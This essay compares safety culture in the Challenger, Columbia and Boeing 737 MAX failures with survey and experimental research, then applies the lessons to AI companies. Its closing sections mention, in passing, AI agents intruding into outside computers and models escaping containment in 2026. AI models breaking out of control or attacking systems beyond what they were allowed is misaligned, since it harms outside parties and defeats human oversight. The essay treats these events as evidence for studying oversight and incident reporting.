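Thiokol had designed the joint so that hot gas would never touch the rings. After gas did reach them, engineers worked out how much damage a ring could survive and treated the difference between that and the damage they expected as a safety margin. In 1984 they predicted erosion of at most 0.090 inches, and a ring with 0.095 inches missing had still sealed in the laboratory, which left a margin of about 5%. *The "Cog in the Machine" Manifesto* (Allinson, 1998) quotes the answer of Richard Feynman, a physicist on the Commission. If a beam in a new bridge cracks a third of the way through under its expected load, the bridge has no safety factor, rather than a safety factor of three, because the beam was not supposed to crack.

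Managers also missed the effect of cold. They looked only at flights with damaged rings, which had taken off at anything from 53 to 75°F, and saw no pattern. A pattern appears when the undamaged flights are included. Rings in the main joints were damaged on all four launches at 63°F or below, but on only three of the 20 warmer ones. If temperature had no effect, all four cold launches would be among the seven with damage only about once in 300 times. The Commission chose the temperature dividing cold from warm after the accident, which makes the pattern look a little stronger than it was. But the forecast for Challenger's launch was 26°F, far colder than for any earlier flight.

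### The call on the night before the launch

On the evening of 27 January, Thiokol's engineers told Marshall by conference call that NASA should not launch with the O-rings below 53°F. Roger Boisjoly, who knew the joints well, described the jet-black grease he had found after the coldest previous flight. When someone asked him to quantify his concern, he said he couldn't.

Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the boosters for Marshall, objected that Thiokol was proposing a new launch rule on the eve of a launch, and that the rule might force NASA to wait until April. His colleague George Hardy said he was appalled by Thiokol's recommendation but would not launch against it, which gave Thiokol a veto in practice.

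Thiokol asked for five minutes to confer privately and took thirty. Boisjoly and another engineer, Arnold Thompson, argued against launching until they saw that nobody was listening. A senior manager then told Robert Lund, the vice president for engineering, to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Four managers approved the launch without polling the engineers. In every earlier review, Thiokol had needed to prove that it was ready to launch, but Lund later testified that this time "we had to prove to them that we weren't ready." Nobody could show that the rings would fail, because they had survived the previous cold launch. OpenAI's expert testers were in a similar position in April 2025, when they had only an impression to set against good test results.

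Mulloy and his superior, Stanley Reinartz, told neither the programme manager nor the head of space flight about the argument. They considered it a booster problem that people at their level had settled. The launch director testified that he would have stopped the countdown if he had known. The Rogers Commission concluded that Thiokol's managers had reversed themselves "to accommodate a major customer", and criticised Marshall for trying to resolve serious problems internally. It also found weaknesses in NASA's safety organisation, and noted that nobody had thought to invite a safety representative to the call. Marshall's head of quality assurance reported to the director who oversaw development of the hardware. From 1983, Marshall no longer had to tell Houston about most booster problems.

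NASA redesigned the joint, adding a third O-ring and heaters, and set up a safety office at headquarters whose head reported to NASA's administrator. Shuttles flew again in September 1988.

### Whether the managers knew

According to *Power to Explore*, NASA's history of the Marshall centre, the Commission concluded that managers either knew or should have known that the joints were hazardous. If they knew, they risked seven lives to keep to a schedule, but if they didn't, the inquiry has to explain how competent people missed the danger.

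The sociologist Diane Vaughan began studying the Challenger accident as a case of misconduct. In *Theorizing disaster*, Vaughan (2004) describes giving up this idea in the thirteenth month, when she found that supposed violations had followed NASA's own rules. A waiver, for instance, was a signed document that NASA issued after an extra review, but the Commission had taken it to mean that managers ignored a rule. The words "acceptable risk", which had shocked Feynman, also appeared in the paperwork for other shuttle parts, because engineers had to judge whatever risk remained after their safety work.

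Vaughan found a process she called the normalisation of deviance. Each time engineers discovered damage, they first treated it as a sign of danger, then analysed it and reclassified it as acceptable. When the next flight returned safely, the decision became a precedent for accepting slightly worse damage. Managers and engineers made these decisions together, using risk assessments produced by the same engineers who later opposed the launch. In her view, tight budgets and schedules contributed mostly by shaping what everyone regarded as ordinary engineering. Senior reviewers could not correct the mistake because they received only two pages and a ten-minute talk summarising a day of argument at the lowest level.

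The philosopher Robert Allinson rejects this account because it treats the managers as cogs in a machine. NASA had chosen Thiokol although its bid ranked last of four on engineering design, and nobody told the astronauts about the O-rings. On the final night, the engineers who knew the joint best opposed the launch, but four managers overruled them. Allinson argues that nobody can prove a launch is certain to fail, so the managers had no right to demand such proof. He thinks calling the result a mistake hides who was responsible.

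Vaughan explains the years before 1986 better than Allinson does. The engineers would probably not have kept signing the analyses if only their managers had been gambling. But she overstates how much the engineers and managers agreed. In October 1985 Robert Ebeling, a Thiokol manager, began a report on the O-ring work with the word "HELP!", and he came to believe that the company should ship no more motors until it had fixed the joint. He testified that he had said so, but "not to the right people". Allinson is stronger on the night before the launch, when the managers heard a specific objection and kept it from their superiors. But he cannot show that they believed the engineers and launched anyway, and they may have been sincere when they said the evidence was inconclusive.

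Punishment can deter people who knowingly take forbidden risks. In *Rational choice, situated action and the social control of organizations*, Vaughan argues that it does little in organisations where the risk has come to seem normal, since nobody thinks they are doing anything wrong. These organisations need reviewers from outside the group that accepted the risk, who can compare the latest result with the original requirement instead of with the last exception made to it.

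### Columbia and the foam

On 16 January 2003, 82 seconds after Columbia's launch, a large piece of insulating foam fell off the fuel tank and hit the left wing. When the shuttle re-entered the atmosphere on 1 February, hot gas entered the wing through the damage and the shuttle broke up, killing all seven astronauts.

NASA's design rules did not allow the shuttle's external tank to shed debris that could endanger the shuttle, but foam had come off on at least 65 of the 79 flights with usable pictures. Those shuttles had all returned, so managers came to see the dents left by the foam as a maintenance problem. In October 2002 a large piece struck a booster. The next Flight Readiness Review accepted an argument for continuing to fly, and managers postponed the deadline for explaining the foam loss until after Columbia's launch. *System Effects*, Vaughan's later comparison of the Challenger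 and Columbia accidents, points out that NASA ran the shuttle like a routine vehicle when it was still experimental. Every mission had anomalies, so neither the foam loss nor the O-ring damage looked as alarming before the accidents as it did afterwards.

A second gate came during the flight, when a mission management team could have ordered pictures and planned a rescue. Engineers who had seen film of the strike tried three times to get images from military satellites or telescopes. Managers cancelled or refused the requests, partly because nobody had submitted a formal requirement and partly because they believed that foam could not do serious harm. One engineer, Rodney Rocha, wrote an email calling the refusal close to irresponsible but never sent it. The engineers had to estimate the damage with a model tested on pieces hundreds of times smaller than the one that hit the shuttle. Like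 the engineers at Thiokol, they had to prove that the situation was unsafe, but this time without the pictures that might have proved it.

The Columbia Accident Investigation Board warned that inquiries that stop at a technical flaw and an individual's error lead organisations to repair the part, replace the person and wrongly believe the problem is solved. Space.com's *Columbia Report Faults NASA Culture, Government Oversight* (2003) reports the Board's conclusion that NASA's culture contributed to the loss of Columbia as much as the foam did. Years of limited resources also played a part, in the Board's view. In PBS's *Columbia report background*, Board member John Logsdon said that NASA had cut the shuttle's budget and workforce by 40% during the 1990s.

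Warwick reported in Flightglobal that the Board made 29 recommendations, 15 of which NASA had to carry out before the next flight. The Board had no confidence that extra vigilance after an accident would keep the shuttle safe for more than a few years. According to the summary published by Spaceflight Now, its main organisational remedy was an independent technical authority with complete control over specifications and any waivers to them. Until then, managers responsible for the schedule and budget could also waive technical rules. Under the Board's plan, a manager who wanted to fly with a known fault would need permission from an engineer who gained nothing from the launch.

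NASA gave this authority to its chief engineer and later spread it among engineers at its centres. In June 2006 the chief engineer and the head of safety both voted against launching the shuttle Discovery because foam might still come off the tank. NASA's administrator, Michael Griffin, overruled them, reasoning that the crew could shelter on the space station if the shuttle was damaged. Discovery landed safely, but that doesn't prove he was right, just as earlier safe landings didn't prove that the O-rings were safe. The dissent did reach the person making the decision, though, and he had to defend his choice in public.

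### The Boeing 737 MAX

A Lion Air 737 MAX crashed in Indonesia on 29 October 2018, and an Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX crashed on 10 March 2019, killing 346 people in total. In both crashes, a faulty sensor triggered software called MCAS, which repeatedly pushed the nose down. Boeing had added MCAS because the MAX's larger engines changed how the aircraft handled. The aircraft had two such sensors, but MCAS used only one at a time.

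Boeing's safety analysis of the MCAS software left out several important factors. An early version of the software could move the tail's control surface by 0.6 degrees at a time. Boeing later raised this to as much as 2.5 degrees, but some of the FAA officials responsible for the system did not learn of the change. Boeing had not analysed what would happen if the software activated repeatedly, and it assumed that pilots would recognise the fault and correct it within seconds. The US National Transportation Safety Board found in 2019 that Boeing had tested this assumption without the other alarms that a failed sensor would set off in the cockpit.

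The review gate for the Boeing 737 MAX was FAA certification, much of which the agency had delegated to Boeing. The authorised representatives who check designs on the FAA's behalf are Boeing employees. The FAA initially delegated 28 of the 87 certification plans, and by November 2016 it had delegated 79 of 91.

The most important early warning came in 2012, when a Boeing test pilot in a simulator took more than ten seconds to respond to a false MCAS activation and judged the outcome catastrophic. The transportation committee of the US House of Representatives reported in 2020 that at least four of the authorised representatives knew of this result, and it found no evidence that anyone had told the FAA.

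In 2016, while the MAX was going through certification, Boeing surveyed its representatives who acted for the FAA. Of those who answered, 39% said they had perceived undue pressure, and 29% were worried about the consequences of reporting it. These figures do not prove that pressure changed any decision about MCAS, but they show that a large share of the representatives doubted they could act for the FAA without risk to themselves.

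In December 2018, after the first crash, FAA analysts estimated that the MAX fleet would have about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime if the fault was not corrected. The agency had already told pilots how to respond to the fault, and it let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing rewrote the software. The second crash came three months after the estimate. This gate failed for a different reason than certification did, because officials had the evidence and the power to act but judged that they had time to wait for the new software.

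US airlines could not fly the Boeing 737 MAX again until late 2020. Its new flight-control software compares both angle-of-attack sensors and activates only once per event. Congress required the FAA to individually approve the Boeing employees who act on the agency's behalf, and made it illegal for the company to interfere with them. Prosecutors charged one person, a Boeing pilot who had dealt with the FAA over training, and a jury acquitted him in 2022.

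The same law set up an expert panel on Boeing's safety culture, which reported in February 2024 after more than 250 interviews. It found a disconnect between senior managers and other staff over safety. Boeing had reorganised the unit of representatives who gave approvals on the FAA's behalf, so that managers had fewer chances to punish them for refusing. But more than five years after the first crash, managers could still do so through decisions about pay and layoffs.

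### What inquiries can establish

Inquiries are very good at establishing who knew what, and when, because investigators can compel testimony and seize documents that outside researchers would not normally see. Vaughan could draw on more than 122,000 pages of NASA records because of the Commission's work. An inquiry can also establish some facts without a comparison group, such as that Thiokol's warning never reached the head of space flight.

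Accident inquiries are less reliable about causes, because they study only organisations that have failed. More than 700 shuttle parts were in the same danger category as the booster joints, and NASA applied the same "acceptable risk" procedure to the whole shuttle, but most of those parts never caused an accident. Accepting known flaws may have been necessary for the Challenger disaster, but it doesn't explain why the joint was the part that failed.

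Investigators also know which warning turned out to be right. In experiments published in 1975, the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff gave people accounts of historical events and told some of them the outcome. Those people rated that outcome as more likely than the others did, even when he asked them to answer as if they did not know it. Vaughan believes something similar happened to the Commission. It took Boisjoly's use of "catastrophe" in a 1985 memo as a dramatic alarm, but "catastrophe" was also NASA's standard label for the worst type of failure. The same caution applies to officials who said they would have stopped the launch, since they said so after seven people had died.

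"Poor culture" is an especially easy conclusion for accident investigators to reach, because any large organisation has unanswered memos and employees who feel pressure. If the accident itself counts as evidence that the culture was bad, the explanation is circular. The term also leaves the remedy unclear. *Managing the Risks of Organizational Accidents* (Reason, 1997) describes a dispute over whether culture is something an organisation "has", which managers can change with new practices, or something it "is", which grows out of the beliefs of all its members. The agreement between the two shuttle inquiries is also weaker evidence than it seems, because Vaughan helped the Columbia Board with its report.

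A fair test would compare these organisations with similar ones that did not fail. *Reflections on safety*, an essay on the OECD's AI policy site by a former spacecraft engineer, proposes the US Navy's SUBSAFE programme as a model for AI developers. The Navy set it up in 1963, after the submarine Thresher sank, to check everything that keeps water out of a hull. The Navy lost 16 submarines in accidents between 1915 and 1963 and has not lost a certified submarine since. Submarines also improved greatly over that time, which may explain part of the record. Researchers who studied aircraft carriers and air traffic control in the 1980s picked organisations for their good records, so they had the opposite problem to accident investigators, who study organisations that failed.

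A good safety record can also be due to luck. NASA managers told Feynman that the chance of losing a shuttle was 1 in 100,000, while engineers put it nearer 1 in 100, and NASA eventually lost two in 135 flights. At that loss rate, an organisation would have a 55% chance of completing 40 flights without a loss. By the 3/*n* rule, an organisation would need about 200 flights without a loss to show that it was probably safer than the shuttle programme.

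Researchers would therefore need to choose organisations by the hazard they face, before knowing which will have an accident, and count how often each one takes that risk. They would need equally good records from all of them, which is difficult because organisations that avoid accidents rarely have to disclose theirs. The people grading each decision should not know how it turned out. Since disasters are rare, the researchers would also have to count lesser events, such as unexplained faults and overruled objections. AI companies could start keeping such records now, with an entry for every release that somebody opposed, including those that went well.

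## What surveys, experiments and AI companies show about culture

Survey researchers can avoid the accident investigators' bias towards failures by questioning staff at hundreds of workplaces and then tracking which ones have accidents. No AI company has published a study of this kind, so the evidence about AI companies comes mostly from their employees' public statements.

### Safety climate and injuries

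Most of this research measures safety climate, which is what employees say in questionnaires about how high a priority safety is at work. Researchers typically ask whether managers act quickly when somebody reports a hazard. They then compare the scores with injuries, and a negative correlation means that workplaces with a better climate tend to have fewer injuries.

Two meta-analyses, which pool the results of many studies, separated injuries before the survey from injuries after it. One is by the psychologist Sharon Clarke (2006). The other, *Safety Climate and Injuries* (Beus, Payne and colleagues, 2010), quotes Clarke's figures.

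| Meta-analysis | Whose climate score | Correlation with past injuries | Correlation with later injuries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clarke | Individuals and groups combined | −0.22 | −0.33 |
| Beus and colleagues | Groups | −0.29 | −0.24 |
| Beus and colleagues | Individuals | −0.16 | Too few studies |

If a poor safety climate causes injuries, survey scores should predict later injuries. But people also judge their employer by past injuries, so the scores may partly reflect accidents they remember. Clarke's figures favour the first explanation, and those of Beus and colleagues slightly favour the second. However, Beus and colleagues had only 251 groups for past injuries and 448 for later ones, and the margins of error overlap. Climate and injuries probably affect each other.

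A correlation of −0.24 is modest. Suppose researchers rank 100 workplaces by climate and again by later injuries. Of the 50 with the worse climate, about 29 would fall in the half with more injuries, compared with 21 of the 50 with the better climate. Results also varied so much between studies that the link could be zero or reversed in some settings.

The most dependable predictor of later injuries was whether staff thought managers were committed to safety (a correlation of −0.30). Climate scores predicted less well when researchers counted injuries over a longer period, so a company can't survey its staff once and rely on the result for years. Christian, Bradley and colleagues (2009), in *Workplace Safety*, also compared climate with workers' own knowledge and motivation, which were most closely linked to how safely people behaved. Accidents were most closely linked to a group's shared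 climate.

*Safety Climate and Safety Outcomes* (Jiang, Lavaysse and Probst, 2019) pooled 120 samples with more than 81,000 people. Industry-specific questionnaires tracked safe behaviour more closely than general ones. An AI company would therefore need its own questions, such as whether a researcher could delay a training run without damaging their career. Newer studies often still can't separate cause from effect. *Association between safety climate, safety participation, safety compliance, and occupational injuries*, a 2025 study of building workers in Ethiopia, measured everything at one time and notes that injuries may have shaped the safety climate.

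All these figures depend on workers reporting their injuries. Beus and colleagues cite a US government audit that suggested up to two-thirds of workplace injuries go unreported, partly because workers fear discipline. If workers are most afraid where the climate is worst, the most dangerous workplaces may look safer than they are.

### Why better teams reported more errors

In the 1990s, Amy Edmondson, who studies organisations at Harvard, surveyed eight hospital teams and compared their answers with the medication errors that investigators had found on their wards. She expected well-led teams to make fewer errors, but they had higher error rates. The highest rate among the teams was about ten times the lowest.

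Edmondson suspected that the better teams were more willing to talk about errors. A second researcher, who had seen neither the error rates nor the survey answers, observed the teams and interviewed their members. In *Learning from Mistakes Is Easier Said Than Done* (1996), Edmondson reported that his ranking of how openly the teams discussed mistakes closely matched their ranking by detected errors. Eight teams is a very small sample, and nobody knew how many errors each team actually made. But the explanation is plausible. A team that makes 20 errors and reports 16 would look four times worse than a team that makes 40 and reports four, even though it made half as many.

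Edmondson later called what these teams shared "psychological safety", the belief that people can admit a mistake, ask a question or disagree without being humiliated or punished. *Making It Safe* (2006), by Ingrid Nembhard and Edmondson, surveyed 1,440 staff in 23 intensive care units for newborns. Doctors felt safer speaking up than nurses did, but the gap was smaller in units whose leaders invited everyone's views.

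If one AI company publishes thirty incidents in a year and its rival publishes two, an outsider can't tell which has better controls. A fair comparison would require someone independent to look for incidents at both companies, such as embedded evaluators who search the same kinds of logs at each.

### How lucky escapes change people's judgement

Even when people report a near miss, they may draw the wrong lesson from it. Dillon and Tinsley (2008), in *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk*, asked students and NASA employees and contractors to rate the manager of a space mission. The manager made the same decisions in every version of the story, but the mission either succeeded, failed or escaped failure by luck. Participants rated the lucky manager about as highly as the successful one, and both much higher than the one whose mission failed.

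In further experiments, participants decided whether to drive a simulated Mars rover through a dust storm. Those who learned that earlier drives had narrowly avoided damage were more likely to take the risk than those who didn't know.

Some of this optimism could be reasonable, because each safe drive is some evidence that the risk is low. But Dillon and Tinsley found that people with near-miss information felt safer without necessarily lowering their estimate of the probability. This fits NASA's experience before the two shuttle accidents, when each safe return made the next launch seem more acceptable.

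The wording of a near-miss report also matters. In *How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making* (Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin, 2012), people took more risks when they saw a near miss as a disaster that did not happen, and more precautions when they saw it as one that almost happened. The scenarios included hurricanes and deepwater drilling.

These experiments involved imaginary choices with no real consequences for the participants, but records of American airlines from 1990 to 2007 show a similar pattern. In *Airline Safety Improvement Through Experience with Near-Misses* (2016), Peter Madsen, Dillon and Tinsley found that airlines improved after near misses in which the danger was obvious, but not after those without a clear warning. An AI company whose model breaks into an outside computer and does no damage should therefore record what could have happened as well as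 what did.

### A good score before a gas blowout

On 28 November 2004 gas burst from the seabed beneath Snorre Alpha, a Norwegian oil and gas platform with 216 people on board, while a crew was working on an old well. The gas could have ignited. Most people left by helicopter, and 35 stayed to regain control of the well by pumping in heavy drilling mud.

Antonsen's *Assessing safety culture* compares a platform's safety culture survey with two investigations of a blowout there the following year. The platform had scored well in the survey, but the investigators reported that staff had broken procedures, assessed risks poorly and planned the work badly, with too little involvement from managers.

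There are at least two explanations. People who have grown used to shortcuts may honestly give their workplace high marks. Hindsight may also have made the investigators judge ordinary lapses too harshly. *Culture as a tool and stumbling block for learning* (2015), a paper by researchers at Norwegian institutions, criticises the term "poor culture" because using it as an explanation may end the search for causes too soon.

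We can't tell from one platform how often a good score precedes a disaster. The correlations in the meta-analyses are modest, so there will be many exceptions, and a board should not treat a good survey result as evidence that a particular dangerous job is safe. "Good" and "bad" are also crude labels for a whole organisation. *Vulnerability and imagination in the Snorre A gas blowout and recovery* (Wackers and Coeckelbergh, 2008) blames a culture of optimising business performance for the conditions that led to the blowout, and credits the crew's imagination with preventing a catastrophe.

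### Whether a company can change its culture

The psychologist Dov Zohar tried to change a safety climate by changing what supervisors did. Researchers regularly asked workers how often their supervisor had talked with them about safety, and gave each supervisor weekly feedback. In *Modifying Supervisory Practices to Improve Subunit Safety* (2002), Zohar reported that these conversations became more frequent, minor injuries fell and climate scores rose, while supervisors in the comparison groups behaved as before. The intervention was inexpensive and specific, but the study covered one organisation and counted only minor injuries.

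*Safety interventions for the prevention of accidents at work*, a systematic review from 2022, found that programmes to improve safety climate through feedback and leadership training had modest effects, usually over short periods. Physical changes that protect workers whatever they decide, such as a guard that covers a saw blade, worked better. Combining several measures across an organisation also worked well.

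In Michigan, 103 intensive care units tried the combined approach on a larger scale, adopting a short procedure for inserting catheters along with a programme to improve safety culture. Their average rate of bloodstream infections fell from 7.7 to 1.4 per 1,000 days of catheter use within 18 months (Pronovost and colleagues, 2006). English hospitals then copied the scheme, and their infections fell by about 60%. But comparison groups showed that infections fell no faster after units had joined, so most of the fall was probably part of an existing trend (Bion and colleagues, *Matching Michigan*, 2013).

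The evidence for outside inspection is somewhat better. *Scoping review on the effect of labour inspections*, published in 2026, pooled 12 studies and found a 25% lower risk of injury in workplaces that inspectors had visited, with a confidence interval from 3% to 43%. Results varied widely between studies, and the two newest found a reduction of about 11%.

A regulator can also make culture a condition of a licence. In 2009 the Norwegian rail regulator gave the national railway administration a three-year authorisation on condition that it improve its safety management and culture. *Organisational and methodical results from a large scale assessment of safety culture* (Rolfsen, 2017) describes how an outside firm assessed the culture and repeated the assessment a year and a half later. Such a condition gives managers a deadline, but two assessments of one organisation cannot show what would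 have happened without it.

These results are another reason for an AI company to build its most important review gates into its software and reserve training and feedback for situations that no rule covers.

### From injuries to disasters

A company that is good at preventing falls can still be bad at preventing explosions. In March 2005 an explosion at BP's refinery in Texas City killed 15 people. An independent panel led by James Baker, a former US secretary of state, found in 2007 that BP had mistaken declining personal injury rates for a sign that it was managing the risk of fires and explosions well. Workers avoid falls mostly by taking care, but preventing explosions depends on inspections, spare parts and budgets that few workers control.

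Disasters are also too rare for the usual statistics. Suppose a plant with a poor culture has a disaster once in 1,000 years on average, and a plant with a good culture once in 2,000. If researchers watch 100 plants of each kind for ten years, they should expect an average of one disaster in the first group and 0.5 in the second. The chance that neither group has any is about one in five.

Researchers can study smaller failures instead. In *Leading and lagging*, Payne, Bergman and colleagues (2010) compared safety climate with process incidents, such as leaks of dangerous chemicals, over a year. Stephanie Morrow and colleagues (2014) analysed survey answers from 2,876 people at 63 American nuclear power sites. Plants with better culture scores tended to do better on other safety measures at the time, but the evidence about the following year was weaker.

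The findings about speaking up and management commitment probably apply to AI better than the size of any correlation does. They concern how bad news moves through an organization, which mattered as much at NASA and Boeing as on a hospital ward. AI companies may have a harder task in one respect. A builder who ignores a loose scaffold may be the one who falls, but a dangerous model mostly harms strangers, possibly long after its release.

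### What documents establish about AI companies

Documents are the firmest evidence about AI companies, but they describe rules more often than behaviour. In January, OpenAI (2026) published its policy for employees who want to raise concerns. AIWI, a non-profit that supports whistleblowers at AI companies, called it the most comprehensive policy of any frontier developer (*OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy*, 2026). AIWI had sent OpenAI suggestions on an earlier version, so it was partly judging its own advice. The policy is a clear improvement on the non-disparagement terms of 2024, but outsiders can't learn from it how many people have used it or how managers responded.

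OpenAI apparently took weeks to tell Australian officials about its agents' intrusion, a delay that Jackson criticises. Most deadlines in recent AI laws for reporting dangerous incidents are shorter than that. OpenAI began training a model significantly more powerful than Astra on 28 August 2026, by its own account to reporters. At that time, it was also describing new limits on research after its models had attacked outside computers.

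Nobody has published a survey of safety climate among AI companies' own staff, which would be the most useful document. The AI Safety Index includes a survey of companies rather than their staff, and Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) names Alibaba, xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral as the four that didn't reply. AIWI and researchers at Coventry University have opened an anonymous survey to employees of six companies. It covers what stops people from speaking up and how companies handle their concerns. The organisers promise a report, but no results had appeared by early December 2026. They say they won't rank companies. People with grievances may be the most likely to answer.

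### What employees say

The most persistent complaint is that AI companies put product launches ahead of safety. Jan Leike, who led alignment research at OpenAI, resigned in May 2024 and wrote that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products" (Goldman and Kahn, 2024, *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized ‘shiny products’ over AI safety*). Altman agreed that the company had much more to do.

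David Robinson, who had led the writing of the safety reports for OpenAI's major launches, resigned in October 2026 with a similar complaint. He wrote that OpenAI's method of trial and error "guarantees periodic failures", which grow as systems become more capable (Bot Mutiny, *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'*, 2026). He wants AI companies to plan slowly and use layers of backup, as nuclear plants do. OpenAI replied that it was tightening security, working more with outside testers and monitoring its models better, and that it would not let them become more capable than it could safely manage (Constantin, *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards*, 2026).

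Jacob Coxon, who had worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned from Anthropic in September 2026. He said that OpenAI's staff had not absorbed how much was at stake, while Anthropic's staff understood the danger but were "locked in a race to get there first". Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'* that two senior researchers still at Anthropic publicly supported parts of his account. Evan Hubinger put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at more than 10%, and said that Anthropic had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence. Samuel Marks said that the most senior employees were the most worried. Executives at both companies have argued that safety and capability do not inherently conflict, because stronger models usually follow their users' intentions better.

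Other employees describe a fear of speaking out. Daniel Kokotajlo told Fortune (2024) of a "chilling effect" at OpenAI on people trying to publish research about the risks of highly capable AI. OpenAI did not respond to the magazine. On 1 October 2026 The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers, Jasmine Wang, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni, over claims that they had shared confidential information with an outside safety organisation. The three denied mishandling information. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Fired Safety Researchers Deny Misconduct* (2026) quotes their open letter, in which they wrote that the company's messages about the dismissals had made former colleagues "afraid to speak". OpenAI said it had investigated, that the three had committed a "significant breach of trust" and that it had not dismissed them for raising safety concerns.

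Outsiders can't judge this dispute without knowing what information the researchers shared, as Joshua Achiam, a former OpenAI executive, said in comments quoted by a Chinese news site (凤凰网, *OpenAI元老的一封离职信，揭开了奥特曼最不想承认的真相*, 2026). He wanted to know what kind of information could justify such a damaging step, though he did not think safety researchers should be free to reveal any technical secret. Even a justified dismissal can frighten other employees if they can't tell what they are allowed to share.

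People who resign in public are not typical employees. Some are about to start organisations or jobs that benefit from the attention, and some have already made enough money to speak without much risk. Others leave for milder reasons. Miles Brundage, whose departure from OpenAI is covered in Meyer's *OpenAI suffers departure of yet another AI safety expert* (2024), left mainly to work more freely, though he also thought that no company was ready for what it was building. Still, Leike's and Robinson's complaints agree, even though they did different jobs and left more than two years apart. And Hubinger and Marks had something to lose, because they were criticising their current employer.

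### The July 2026 letter

The largest public statement by AI employees is *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). Its signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". They wrote that each company is under intense pressure not to slow down alone. The letter had 1,134 signatures when it appeared on 28 July, according to Stan's *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI* (2026). Nolan later put the number above 1,300.

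The letter is strong evidence that worry about the pace of AI is common inside these companies, but weak evidence of dissent, because the signatories include Dario Amodei, the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta, and others who set the pace. They asked a government for tools and did not ask their own employers to stop anything. The companies also employ many times more people than signed, and nobody knows why the rest didn't. Some may have disagreed, and others may not have wanted their names on a public list.

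### What outsiders can infer

Inferring a bad culture from the escapes of AI models in 2026 would repeat the circular reasoning that weakens some accident inquiries. A careful company could also have an escape, because nobody has much experience of containing such models. OpenAI may have notified Australia late because it wanted to hide the incident, or because its staff needed weeks to work out what the agents had done. Showing that the company knew and kept quiet would require dated internal messages.

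The number of complaints is also a poor guide to a company's culture. AIWI collected 16 cases in which insiders anonymously raised concerns through journalists between March 2025 and February 2026. Six were about OpenAI and five about xAI. By Edmondson's reasoning, a company with few public complaints may have contented staff, frightened staff or less attention from reporters. AIWI also did not ask the companies for their side.

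Several well-placed people have said that launch pressure made OpenAI less careful, and the May 2024 launch of GPT-4o, with about a week of safety testing, fits their account. This evidence supports only a limited conclusion about the company. Testimony about Anthropic concerns the race between companies more than managers ignoring warnings. Much less public testimony has come out of Google DeepMind, Meta and the Chinese developers, so outsiders know less about their cultures.

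### Signs that an outsider can check

A journalist, regulator or large customer can look for actions that cost a company something and leave a record.

| Sign | What to look for | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Launches stopped | The reason for the stop, and what changed before a later release | The company announces only the stops that make it look good |
| Dissent recorded | How many people objected, who read the objection and how they answered | Staff object only to minor matters |
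| Incidents published | The dates of discovery, notice to victims and publication, with near misses included | The count falls because people have stopped reporting |
| Treatment of objectors | Whether they still have comparable work a year later | The company calls their departure misconduct or a reorganisation |

OpenAI's cancellation of GPT-6.1 Astra is a good example of the first sign, because the company gave reasons and lost a planned launch. Dissent is harder to see, but a company could publish the number of formal objections to each release without naming anyone, and let an embedded evaluator confirm the total. A year with many releases and no objections should raise doubts about whether people feel able to object.

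The delay between discovering an incident and giving notice of it is more informative than the total number of incidents, since a company can't shorten the delay by discouraging reports. Outsiders should also check whether the list includes events that did no damage. If it doesn't, the company may be treating near misses as successes.

Judging how objectors fare requires comparing them with similar colleagues. Among the six named whistleblowers in AIWI's case studies, most of them from other technology companies, three founded organisations, one still works for the same employer, and one won two legal cases against Tesla but remains unemployed. These are famous cases, so they offer little evidence about the employee who objects in a meeting and hears nothing more. Suppose 20 people formally object to releases in one year and five have left a year later, compared with 12% of similar colleagues.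 Even if objectors were no more likely to leave than those colleagues, five or more of the 20 would leave about one time in twelve, so a single year's figures would be weak evidence that objectors fare worse. A company that published the same figures for three or four years would give outsiders and its own staff a much better idea of what happens to people who object.
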